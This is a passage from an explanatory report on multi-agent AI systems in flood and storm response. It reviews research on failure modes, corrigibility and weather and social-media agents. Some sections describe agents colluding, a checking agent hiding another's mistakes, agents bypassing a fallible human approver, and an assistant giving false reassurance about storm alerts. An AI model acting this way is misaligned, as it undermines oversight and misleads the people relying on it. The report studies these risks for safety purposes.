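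The network causes the failure at Mill Bridge, where the two agents have the same aim. On the river road, the assistants have perfect information but fail because of their aims. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) bases its classification of failures on this difference.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but fail to act together successfully. This often happens when there are several good solutions, but each works only if all the agents choose it, such as driving on the left or driving on the right. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American rule of moving right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian rule of moving left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Testing each trained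 copy separately would have found no fault, because each followed its own rule correctly.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate by agents whose objectives partly differ. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly as any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. The hour-long queue on the river road therefore counts as conflict, although no assistant is trying to harm anyone. They also give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Before a storm, assistants could do the same with hotel rooms on high ground, and families without an assistant would find every hotel full.

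Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually because it harms someone else. In the standard case, a group of sellers use pricing programs that keep prices high. Programs can learn to do this without instructions, and may already have done so at German petrol stations. Hammond and colleagues also include agents that work together against their own principals' wishes. For example, an agent that is supposed to check another agent's work might help hide the other's mistakes.

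Miscoordination, conflict and collusion need different remedies. When agents share an objective, one can announce a plan and the others can follow it, since none gains by lying. On the river road an announcement would achieve little, and the assistants would need a toll, an enforceable rule or some reason to trust one another. Better communication would make collusion easier. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems improve, but think conflict and collusion could get worse. Anderson adds that training can reduce one failure while making another more likely. Agents that learn to defer to a group may collude more readily, while agents that learn to resist exploitation may become aggressive.

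However, the classification depends on the agents' objectives, which the duty officer can't observe. The officer's screen would look the same whether the traffic agent left Mill Bridge open because it missed a message or because the roads authority had told it to keep traffic moving.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors, which can lead to these failures largely regardless of the agents' objectives.

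| Risk factor | Meaning | Possible example in the storm city |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack | A hotel's agent hides how many rooms are free |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes the whole group's behaviour | Many agents copy one news feed, which carries last year's photograph |
| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour harmful behaviour | Residents switch to whichever assistant pushes hardest for its user |
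| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in loops | Road closures cause angry posts, which lead to more closures |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others can rely on | An assistant promises to leave at seven and leaves at five |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Harmless answers from several agents together reveal which houses are empty |
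| Multi-agent security | Links between agents create new ways to attack | A false agent card lets an intruder request a phone alert |

The report doesn't claim that its list is complete or that the factors are separate, and it gives no probabilities. It also leaves out almost all the benefits of using many agents, such as having a spare when one fails. It can help the city decide what to check for, but not whether four agents are riskier than one.

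### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

A city with four bridges gives each bridge its own agent, which may close the bridge if at least one other is open. At five o'clock all four agents check, find the other bridges open, and close their own. Nobody can then leave the city, even though every agent followed a sensible safety rule.

A safety property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether corrigibility composes. In Nayebi's (2026) general sense, a corrigible system remains open to correction, shutdown or modification by people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes other criteria, including not deceiving people and repairing a broken shutdown button. Agrawal and colleagues use a narrower test, in which an agent is corrigible if, by its own estimate, waiting for a person's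 approval is at least as good as acting at once or switching itself off.

An agent can pass this test simply because it is uncertain. Suppose the messaging agent has drafted a warning that has a 60% chance of doing good, worth +10, and a 40% chance of causing needless alarm, worth −10. Sending it at once is worth 2 on average, and deleting it is worth 0. Waiting for the duty officer's decision is worth 6 if the officer never makes a mistake, because the officer will approve good warnings and block bad ones. If the officer is wrong 30% of the time, waiting is still worth 3. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as sending at once, and beyond that the agent would do better by bypassing the officer.

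Agrawal and colleagues derive a general limit. If the agent's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is, the agent is corrigible when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

When σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits if the mean is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the person is twice as erratic, the range halves.

The model then adds a second agent. One person oversees both agents, which choose at the same moment whether to act, wait or switch off. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is switched off. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent could do better by changing only its own choice. The group is corrigible if waiting together is a Nash equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which an agent would do better by not waiting.

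When the value of actions taken together is the sum of their separate values, agents that are each corrigible alone remain corrigible together, however many there are. Otherwise, corrigibility can fail. For example, closing a bridge and sending a warning may be worth more together than separately. Suppose the traffic agent and the messaging agent each value their own action at 0.4, which is below the limit of 0.5, so each would wait for approval if it were alone. If doing both adds 0.15 and the traffic agent is going to close the bridge anyway, the warning contributes 0.55, which is over the limit, so the messaging agent does better by sending it at once. The same is true of the traffic agent if the messaging agent is going to send the warning, so both acting without approval is an equilibrium.

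Disagreement can have the same effect. In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. Each estimates the value of its own campaign at +0.48 and the other's at −0.48, and if both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60. If the second agent is switched off, the first prefers waiting for the manager's decision (0.49) to launching (0.48). If the second agent launches, the first prefers launching (−0.10) to waiting (−0.18), because the manager might run only the other campaign. The only equilibrium is for both to launch without waiting, although by their own estimates both would do better if both waited.

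The proof is sound, but several of its assumptions limit how far it applies to the storm city. In the advertising example, "acting" means overriding the manager's off switch. If the harness holds every phone alert until the officer approves it, the messaging agent doesn't have that option, whatever it estimates. The result is therefore a good argument for enforcing approval in software instead of relying on each agent's willingness to wait.

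The failure also requires a fallible person. If the officer never made a mistake, waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the other agent did. The agents must also already be close to the limit. The bonus of 0.15 changes the decision only of agents whose estimate is between 0.35 and 0.5, and the advertising agents prefer waiting by only 0.01 when they are alone. Agrawal and colleagues write that failure is "the norm" across many ways of combining values, but they leave the supporting plots to a longer version of the paper.

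The agents in the model can't communicate, and they don't revise their estimates when they learn that the other agent disagrees. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example where this matters. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for approval, each country gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. If p is the probability that the other system will act, waiting is worth 6 − 4p and acting is worth 4 − p, so acting is better only when p is above two thirds. Unlike the agents at Mill Bridge, these systems can tolerate a good deal of doubt, so a few messages could probably keep p below that threshold, even over a network that sometimes loses them.

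Even a single agent's corrigibility may be fragile. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that the argument from uncertainty assumes a single decision, a rational person and no downside to asking for feedback. Asking a duty officer does have a downside if the river is rising and the officer takes forty minutes to reply. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single reward can't meet all the broader criteria across a whole class of settings. A city that tested its agents one at a time could therefore miss problems in the individual agents as well as in the group.

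### Feedback loops

The models of voting, routing and approval cover one decision at a time. But in a long emergency, the agents' decisions change the city, and those changes affect their next decisions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, examines these feedback loops. It adopts Jochen Fromm's classification, in which a loop is usually stable if it contains both reinforcing and restraining effects, and unstable if it contains only one kind.

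The strength of the effects matters too. Suppose ten posts about flooding lead the traffic agent to close a road, and the resulting queue prompts five new posts, which lead to further closures and further posts at the same rate. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which levels off near 20 even though nothing restrains it. If every ten posts produced twelve more, the total would grow until something outside the loop stopped it. A city that finds a reinforcing loop therefore has to measure its strength to know whether the growth will level off on its own.

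Darius and colleagues' main example is an electricity market. A weather forecast that is good for energy production pushes several trading programs over their threshold for buying, and the price rises slightly. Trend-following programs detect the rise and buy too. The trade press reports the rising price, and programs that read the news treat the reports as a further reason to buy. The price loses its connection with the cost of electricity until a shock or a wave of selling brings it down. This is the double-counting error, because the programs treat the effects of their own purchases as new evidence.

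Collusion can arise from a similar loop. One seller's program tries a slightly higher price. A competitor's program detects this and raises its own price, because it can keep its customers and earn more from each. The first program records a higher profit and keeps the new price or raises it again. This can happen without any communication between the sellers' managers. Darius and colleagues suggest that the two loops could reinforce each other, with sellers raising prices further while buyers are following a trend.

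Mixing different kinds of agents may make a market more or less stable. Programs that sell when prices are far above costs restrain price rises. Others may make small purchases to imitate the start of a trend, then sell to the trend-followers who arrive. Darius and colleagues expect that such a market could swing between bubbles and collapses in ways nobody could forecast from the individual programs.

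The study also lists risks identified in earlier research. Agents that train on one another's output may gradually get worse. Groups of agents may form echo chambers that keep out corrections, and a small group may come to steer a large one. Agents may also waste a shared resource, overreact to small changes in one another's behaviour, or develop in ways that nobody foresaw. Closely linked agents can amplify one another's errors, but agents with too few links perform badly. In one experiment that Darius and colleagues cite, two agents that couldn't communicate were supposed to collect items, but they chased each other instead of splitting up to cover more ground. Cutting the links between the storm city's agents would therefore stop some false reports from spreading, but would also lead to more duplicated work and more blocked roads.

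These are scenarios, and the study doesn't estimate how likely they are. Its support for herding in energy markets comes from research on earlier crises, such as the 2008 financial crash, in which traders followed one another. Darius and colleagues don't expect mature trading programs to follow prices blindly forever, but they argue that a short period of imitation can be enough to cause damage. This is plausible, though it depends on how many programs imitate at the same time.

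### How often the conditions hold

None of these results shows how often real agents meet its conditions. If the five voting agents share an answer in 5% of cases, the majority is right 93.5% of the time, and the city loses almost nothing by treating them as independent. If they always share an answer, four of the five are a waste of money. The same mathematics applies either way, so the city can only find out how often its agents share an answer by measuring it.

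The models of routing and approval also assume that an agent chooses whatever scores highest for its principal. Language models, which learn largely from human writing and then from further training, may instead follow an instruction, a habit or a social norm. A resident's assistant might choose the hill road because the council asked it to, which would make traffic better than the theory predicts. But an assistant could also misread the travel times and make traffic worse.

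It isn't clear whether similarity between agents is good or bad overall. It weakens a vote, but Hammond and colleagues describe an argument by some decision theorists that it could help agents cooperate. An assistant that expects thousands of copies of itself to reason the same way might conclude that if it picks the river road, they all will. It would then do better to toss a coin. If every copy did so, about half the cars would take each road, and the average trip would fall from an hour to about 45 minutes, without tolls or messages. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models reason like this on a real road.

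Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still fairly rare in early 2025, and called for research on how well tests and simulations match real deployments. Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. The city could measure how often its five agents are all wrong at once by showing them 3,000 old photographs of the underpass for which it already has the right answers. If each agent were right 80% of the time, all five would be wrong on about one photograph if they answered independently, and on about 300 if they shared half their answers.

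## Tests of weather agents and social media agents

The storm city's agents can help one another only if each supplies good information. Researchers have mostly tested whether agents do so by giving them past events with known outcomes and scoring their answers.

### Weather models and weather agents

A weather model starts from measurements of the atmosphere, such as temperature, pressure and wind, and calculates how they will change over the next hours or days. Traditional models solve equations from physics. Newer AI models learn from decades of past weather, and since about 2023 the best of these have matched or beaten the physical models on many standard measures, with far less computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one as a routine service alongside its physical model since February 2025. However, record-breaking floods are rare, so AI models have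 few examples of them to learn from.

A weather agent decides which of these forecasts to fetch, compares them with gauge readings and official warnings, works out what they mean for a particular place and proposes action. It can make mistakes in these steps even when the forecast is good. The storm city's weather agent, for example, could receive a perfect rainfall forecast and still apply it to the wrong river, or recommend sandbags when people need to leave.

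### The SIREN benchmark

In July 2026, Ni and colleagues released SIREN-Bench, a test that covers the whole warning chain. Its 600 questions are about extreme weather in the United States in 2021 and cover twelve kinds of hazard, including floods, tornadoes and drought. The answers come largely from government records of storms, damage and disaster response. Sixty-four questions are on identifying the hazard, 160 on predicting its course, 192 on estimating the harm and 160 on choosing a response. In the other 24, an agent takes one event through all four stages.

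Each answer scores between 0 and 1. A multiple-choice answer must match exactly, while a location earns partial credit if it is close. A written warning scores according to how many of the essential points it contains. For a number, the score is

1 / (1 + e)

where e is the error as a fraction of the true value. An agent that predicts 20 injuries when there were 10 scores 0.5. But an agent that predicts no injuries also scores 0.5, whatever the true number, so a score near 0.5 on these questions may reflect very little skill.

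Ni and colleagues tested five existing agent frameworks. Zephyrus gives a language model programming tools for weather data and forecasts. EWE diagnoses extreme weather using a plan based on meteorological knowledge, and ClimAgent handles open-ended climate research. ClimateAgent uses several specialised agents, which split up a question and correct their own code. HVR-Met repeatedly checks unusual signals and revises its plan. Ni and colleagues compared these with the four versions of their own agent, SIREN, which differ in how they use past events. They ran each framework on three language models, but used only Gemini for the chains.

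| Agent | Single stages, Qwen3.7-Plus | Single stages, GPT-5.4 mini | Single stages, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Whole chain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyrus | 0.329 | 0.301 | 0.274 | 0.240 |
| EWE | 0.318 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.268 |
| ClimAgent | 0.335 | 0.322 | 0.307 | 0.286 |
| ClimateAgent | 0.351 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.257 |
| HVR-Met | 0.342 | 0.251 | 0.316 | 0.254 |
| SIREN, no past events | 0.278 | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0.268 |
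| SIREN, looks up similar events | 0.441 | 0.414 | 0.410 | 0.379 |
| SIREN, distils procedures from past events | 0.406 | 0.355 | 0.332 | 0.303 |
| SIREN, trains predictive models on past events | 0.443 | 0.386 | 0.340 | 0.255 |

None of the five existing frameworks scored above 0.351. Without past events, SIREN scored about the same as they did, and worse on Qwen, so its advantage comes mainly from the record of earlier cases. On Qwen, looking up similar events raised the score for choosing a response from 0.253 to 0.537, but the score for predicting a hazard's course rose only from 0.226 to 0.230. This makes sense because officials tend to respond to similar disasters in similar ways, but a storm may not follow the same path as an earlier one.

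The past cases were also prepared as questions and answers in the same way as the test, so the agent may have learned what a typical answer looks like as well as how emergencies develop. A city's archive of incident reports might help less because it isn't in that format.

The chains broke down in the middle:

| Stage of the chain | Five existing frameworks | SIREN, looks up similar events |
|---|---|---|
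| Identify the hazard | 0.225 to 0.317 | 0.342 |
| Predict its course | 0.083 to 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Estimate the harm | 0.025 to 0.180 | 0.275 |
| Choose a response | 0.472 to 0.586 | 0.731 |

A score of 0.125 is equivalent to three correct predictions in 24 events. The agents still scored fairly well on the response, which suggests that they could recommend sensible standard measures without correctly predicting where the storm was going. This is a problem for the duty officer, who sees the recommendation first. "Move to higher ground and avoid the underpass" is good advice in almost any flood, so the officer can't tell from it whether the agent has the right district or hour.

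Ni and colleagues also looked for evidence that errors pass from stage to stage. They found that agents estimated harm better in events where they had done better on the first two stages, with a correlation of 0.589 on a scale from −1 to 1. The other four correlations were between 0.196 and 0.282. They take all five as confirmation, but with 24 chains, a correlation below about 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Even the 0.589 correlation may have arisen because unusual storms are hard at every stage.

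The scores probably understate what the best systems could do in late 2026, since GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are small, cheap models. On the other hand, the 2021 storms happened before the models were trained, so the training data may include reports of them. The agents also worked from complete archives, whereas in a real emergency, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, data arrive late or not at all.

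### When an agent can't see the warning

An agent that answers without the data it needs can be dangerous. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) began with an incident in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. A version of a weather assistant that had no access to official alerts said there were none, although the US National Weather Service had issued two.

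To find out how common this is, Fadurudeen recorded real alerts and the local weather at the time over four days in October 2026, so that different versions of the assistant could answer the same cases. The assistant, Stormwise, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and advises people on preparing for severe weather. There were 69 cases with an active alert, 32 American locations without one, and 16 locations abroad that the service doesn't cover.

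Fadurudeen counts a response as false reassurance if an official alert is active and the response says there is no alert (explicit) or no hazard or threat (implicit). Responses that mention the alert but play it down, or that discuss the wrong hazard, don't count. A false alarm is any severity rating other than "none" for an American location without an alert.

| Version of the assistant | False reassurance | False alarm |
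|---|---|---|
| Has alerts and its usual instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Has alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (38%) | 31 of 32 |
| No alerts, with an instruction to disclose this | 31 of 69 (45%) | 32 of 32 |

In a fifth version, the model received only a plain question about how to prepare. In all 69 alert cases, its output was a question about what the user was preparing for, so there was no advice to score.

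All the false reassurance was implicit. The assistant described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but it never repeated the flat denial from Tucson. Access to the alerts eliminated the problem. When the assistant was instead told to disclose that it lacked them, it did so in 12 of the 69 cases and gave false reassurance in 31, up from 26. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement a developer would expect. If the storm city's messaging agent answers residents' questions, its harness should add a notice whenever the alert feed is down, since the model may not do so reliably.

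The false alarms were mostly mild. Of the 28 from the version with alerts and neutral instructions, 27 were rated "minor". Adding a sentence that told the model to state plainly that there were no alerts and not to invent urgency reduced the number of false alarms from 28 to 10. Removing this sentence from the usual instructions made almost no difference, so other parts of those instructions must also help. How much a false alarm matters depends on how people respond to it, which this study didn't measure.

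The finding that alerts help is convincing, but the finding that the usual version gave no false reassurance is less certain. Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person to label the responses. A first round of labelling found false reassurance in 6 of the usual version's 66 responses, and this fell to none under categories that Fadurudeen wrote afterwards. Even the first count is only 9%, well below 38%. An automatic search for telltale phrases caught only 4 of the 57 cases found by hand, and it made the disclosure instruction appear to work when it did not.

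The sample also contains no alerts with the highest severity rating. The computer that recorded the alerts was asleep for 77% of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for flash floods. The study tested only one model.

Fadurudeen also found two ordinary software faults. First, the usual version returned nothing in three alert cases, probably because the answers exceeded a length limit. These were among the most complex cases, when a user would most need an answer. Second, the assistant doesn't check whether an alert is a test, and ten apparent tsunami warnings were tests of the alert system. The same fault in the city's messaging agent could cause an evacuation during a test.

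### Prototypes with specialised parts

*A RAG-Based Multi-Agent LLM System for Natural Hazard Resilience and Adaptation* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes WildfireGPT, a system that advises planners, homeowners and others on wildfire risk. An orchestrator passes the user to three agents in turn. The first asks about the user's job, location and concerns and writes a profile. The second turns the profile into a plan, which the user can correct. The third retrieves fire records, climate projections, census data and research papers and makes recommendations. All three run on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023.

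Xie and colleagues compared WildfireGPT with ChatClimate, a chatbot based on international climate reports, and Perplexity, a commercial search tool. On ten requests for local data, WildfireGPT supplied data for nine, Perplexity for seven and ChatClimate for five. WildfireGPT's data were accurate in eight of nine cases, and Perplexity's in two of eight. But the requests came from WildfireGPT's own case studies, and some named the kind of data it holds. Perplexity found outside evidence for all ten broader questions and WildfireGPT for seven, although Perplexity sometimes relied on weaker sources, including a Reddit post.

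Experts from Argonne National Laboratory, where several of WildfireGPT's developers work, also used the system in ten case studies. They judged between 97% and 100% of its responses relevant on each of six measures, and found that 93% of its conclusions followed from the evidence. The remaining problems included advice for a homeowner in Virginia that drew on studies from the West Coast. In the comparison with the other tools, WildfireGPT received a request for projections under high greenhouse gas emissions, but it had only a moderate scenario and used that without mentioning the change. In a system of several agents, the next agent would have no reason to suspect the substitution unless WildfireGPT passed on the name of the scenario with its results.

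Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular LLM-Agent System for Transparent Multi-Parameter Weather Interpretation*, similarly divide the work of writing a weather report among agents. A meteorologist agent receives an hourly forecast for up to five days and the location's typical temperatures and rainfall. It produces a summary, an explanation, a confidence level and any warnings. A writer agent turns these into a bulletin, and an illustrator agent writes code to draw the charts.

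Sukhorukov and colleagues present examples, such as a cold front approaching a coast, but leave measuring accuracy to future work. The confidence level most needs testing because it comes from the language model's assessment of itself, so a bulletin marked "high confidence" might describe an uncertain forecast. The duty officer needs to know how often such bulletins are right.

The two agents in *From Rule-based to Agentic* control seven pumps in the sewers of a city in eastern China. One agent converts official rain warnings into records of when, where and how hard it will rain. The other combines these records with sensor readings and operators' written experience, and recommends which pumps to start. A final check allows the advice to take effect only near the time of the expected rain and when conditions in the sewers support it. Otherwise, the existing rules start the pumps when a tank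 reaches a set level.

The study simulated ten real rain events from 2015 and 2016. Floods and sewer overflows totalled about 1,166,000 cubic metres under the existing rules and 264,000 with the agents, a reduction of 77%. The reduction in individual events ranged from 69% to 91%. A conventional optimisation method lowered the total further, to 172,000 cubic metres, but it had perfect rain forecasts and complete information about the sewers, which no real operator has. The agents used measurements from 13 points.

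These are the best results among the prototypes, but they don't show that the language models produced them. The agents did well largely because they started pumps early and made room for the rain. A simple rule that starts the pumps whenever an official warning arrives might do the same, but the study didn't test one. Four language models performed about equally well, which also suggests that the warnings and the fixed procedure matter more than the model's reasoning. All ten events came with an official warning, so the simulation can't show how the agents would handle a downpour that nobody predicted, or a warning followed by a dry night.

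*RESPOND* (Sultimov, Mozikov and colleagues, 2026) combines an AI flood forecast with simulated residents. Language models help the residents decide what to do as alerts arrive, roads close and the water rises. An emergency planner can change the scenario and see where crowds form. The storm city could use such a tool to simulate closing Mill Bridge before closing it to real drivers. However, the abstract describes only a live demonstration and doesn't compare the simulated evacuation with a real one. The planner can therefore use the tool to think of possible problems, but not to estimate how many people will leave by each road.

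### Reading social media in a disaster

A social media agent has to reduce thousands of posts to a few lines that an officer can use. It usually collects posts, filters out irrelevant ones, classifies the rest, identifies the places they describe, checks whether the posts are plausible and writes a summary.

*Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects social media posts by keyword or location and keeps those relevant to the area affected by a disaster. Small language models, each trained for one job, then label each post's type, emotion, topic and place, along with the kind of damage it describes. GPT-4 uses the labelled posts to write separate reports for groups such as the press, the police and firefighters.

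Belcastro and colleagues tested the system on a public collection of about 77,000 hand-labelled tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019. They say that field experts preferred its reports to those ChatGPT wrote directly from the raw posts, and that its reports also scored higher on automatic measures. This supports sorting posts before summarising them. But the automatic measures include coherence, and a coherent report can still repeat a rumour.

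Filtering works well when the question is simple. Clark et al. (2025), in *Seeing the Storm*, gave the model Gemini 1.5 Flash 150 video clips that people had posted during three hurricanes. When asked whether a clip showed a weather map, the model scored between 0.88 and 1.00, depending on how the question was worded. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions worked better than open ones. Emergency managers had wanted help finding damage to roads, water and electricity, but the models did so badly at this in early trials that Clark et al. chose an easier task. In one error, the model classified a K-pop video as dangerous weather because there were flames behind the dancers.

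Many of the hurricane clips were weather maps, which emergency managers already get from official sources. Discarding these clips saves time and prevents double counting of official warnings. Repeated warnings are harder to recognise in text, where "Water coming up at Mill Bridge, stay away" could be a resident's observation or a paraphrase of the city's alert.

It is hard to work out from social media posts where damage has occurred. *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026) cites research in which fewer than 1% of tweets carried coordinates. The home town in a user's profile is a poor substitute, because people travel and profiles go out of date. An agent therefore has to look for place names in the text, but many of these places aren't where the damage is. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post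 about a damaged canal embankment in Pakistan. The post names five places, but the disaster didn't directly affect two of them, the dam that feeds the canal and the province it irrigates.

Hameed and colleagues trained language models to identify affected places and types of damage. Their model had an F1 score of 0.74 for places and 0.69 for types of damage. An F1 score combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds. If both shares were 74%, the model would miss 26 of every 100 affected places, and 26 of every 100 places it listed would be wrong. That is accurate enough to suggest where to send a drone, but too unreliable for deciding to close a road.

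Errors also build up across the steps, so the overall result can be mediocre even when each step scores well. Suppose the storm city's agent keeps 90% of the useful posts, classifies 85% of those correctly and finds the right place for 74% of the correctly classified posts. If the errors are independent, only about 57% of the useful posts reach the officer with the correct subject and location.

Rumours are a problem even if all these steps work, because a false post can be easy to classify and locate. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, add a step that compares each post with independent data. They used more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes and the US Geological Survey's estimates of each earthquake's impact. A language model rated each post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own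 confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The system then wrote separate reports for different combinations of plausibility and confidence, so that a surprising claim could be checked rather than discarded.

This is a sensible way to present uncertain information, but the study tested whether the ratings varied and whether they changed the reports, not whether the highly rated posts were true. In the storm city, the comparison would probably use river gauges and the weather agent's forecast. A false post about flooding at Mill Bridge would seem plausible because the forecast predicts a flood there, and a true post about a blocked drain on a hill might seem implausible. If the weather agent then raised its estimate because of the posts rated plausible, it would be using posts selected for agreeing with the forecast as evidence for the forecast.

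None of these steps can recover information from people who don't post. Suppose two districts with 2,000 residents each are equally flooded. In one, 5% of residents post about it, and in the other, where most people are elderly, 0.5% do. The agent receives 100 posts from the first district and 10 from the second, so the first would look far worse on a map of posts. A power cut could reduce the second district's 10 posts to none. The agent should therefore compare the number of posts with what each district normally produces, and the officer shouldn't take a lack of posts as a sign that a district is safe.

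### Weather and social media agents together

A limited search of research preprints found no live trial in which a weather agent and a social media agent worked together. Cities or companies may have run such trials without publishing them as research, so the search is weak evidence that none exists.

Designs for such systems include the flood orchestrator in the sample prompt from *ContextGuard*. Besides its evacuation rule, the prompt forbids the orchestrator to start pumps when the electricity grid is overloaded, and requires a call to the national disaster agency when a major flood has exhausted local emergency resources. These rules are test material for a language model, and the study contains no evidence that they would work in a flood.

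In *Agentic AI for Crisis Informatics*, Thorat, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) go further towards a complete system by proposing a hierarchy of agents that would answer questions during a disaster, using text, images and a record of how facts change over time. The system is still a concept, and they include a plan for evaluating it but leave the testing to future work.

A city could test the combination without waiting for a disaster. It could record forecasts, gauge readings and public posts during ordinary storms, as Fadurudeen did with alerts, and replay them later. One group of duty officers would receive only the weather agent's reports, and another would also receive the social media agent's. The city could compare how early each group issued warnings, how many streets it warned unnecessarily and how many flooded streets it missed. The city would have to record continuously, because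 posts disappear and warnings of the most dangerous conditions may last less than an hour.

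## Experiments on agents working towards a shared goal

A city that installs four agents needs a reason to prefer them to one agent with four sets of tools. A team can search in several places at once, but may lose information at each hand-off. To find out which effect is larger, researchers give a team a shared goal and compare it with a single agent on the same job. The comparison is fair only if the team and the single agent have the same total number of steps. Otherwise, the team may do better just because it did more work.

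### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), researchers from Google and MIT, controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, using the same tools and instructions throughout, and allowed a single agent as many steps as a whole team. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers together. In another, an orchestrator directed the work. In a third, peer agents debated in rounds. A fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between the other agents.

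| Tasks | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Peer agents scored slightly higher than a single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Across all tasks and teams, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. Without the finance tasks, the average loss would be roughly 15%, if every combination of task and team counts equally.

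The finance tasks are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read news about regulation while a second searches company filings and a third studies operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent went through the sources one at a time and tended to cover too few of them.

The planning tasks are set in the game Minecraft, and their steps have to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to craft the wall. The recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the materials, so only the crafting needed doing. The agents' messages to each other used up capacity they needed for the task.

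Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve and coordination still adds overhead. Their results fit this rule only loosely. On office tasks, peer agents outperformed a single agent that already scored 63%, while on command-line tasks, agents with an orchestrator did worse than a single agent that scored only 34%. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems to be a better predictor of whether extra agents help. The finance and planning tasks had almost the same complexity rating, but teams gained up to 81% on finance and lost up to 70% on planning.

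The paper also reports that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

From these results, Kim and colleagues derive a formula that picks the best arrangement in 87% of cases it was not fitted to. It is much worse at predicting scores, explaining 37% of the variation. A simpler version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little.

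### Ways to organise a team

The separate agents in that study may have done badly partly because nothing compared their answers. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) compared five arrangements of agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each arrangement estimated the probability of 100 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the news. The outcomes came after the model's training data ended, and the agents couldn't search the web. A team whose separate answers were averaged did fairly well.

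The study uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% for an event that happened scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
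| Three separate forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with three specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Three agents that debate and revise | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Three agents that continue until they nearly agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The market price about a day before each result scored 0.152. The agents could look up recent prices, so a team that copied those prices might have done as well as any of the five.

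None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant after correcting for the ten pairwise comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take nearly 500 events to confirm that forced agreement is worst, and up to 2,500 to distinguish most of the others. The differences in cost are clearer, though a more efficient program could reduce them. The study didn't compare the teams with a single agent, so it can help a city choose between teams but not decide whether to use a team at all.

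Forced agreement also hides disagreement from the people who use the estimates, and the score doesn't measure this. If three flood agents estimate 30%, 50% and 90% but negotiate until they all report 55%, the duty officer has no reason to ask why their original estimates differed.

### Two programmers and one program

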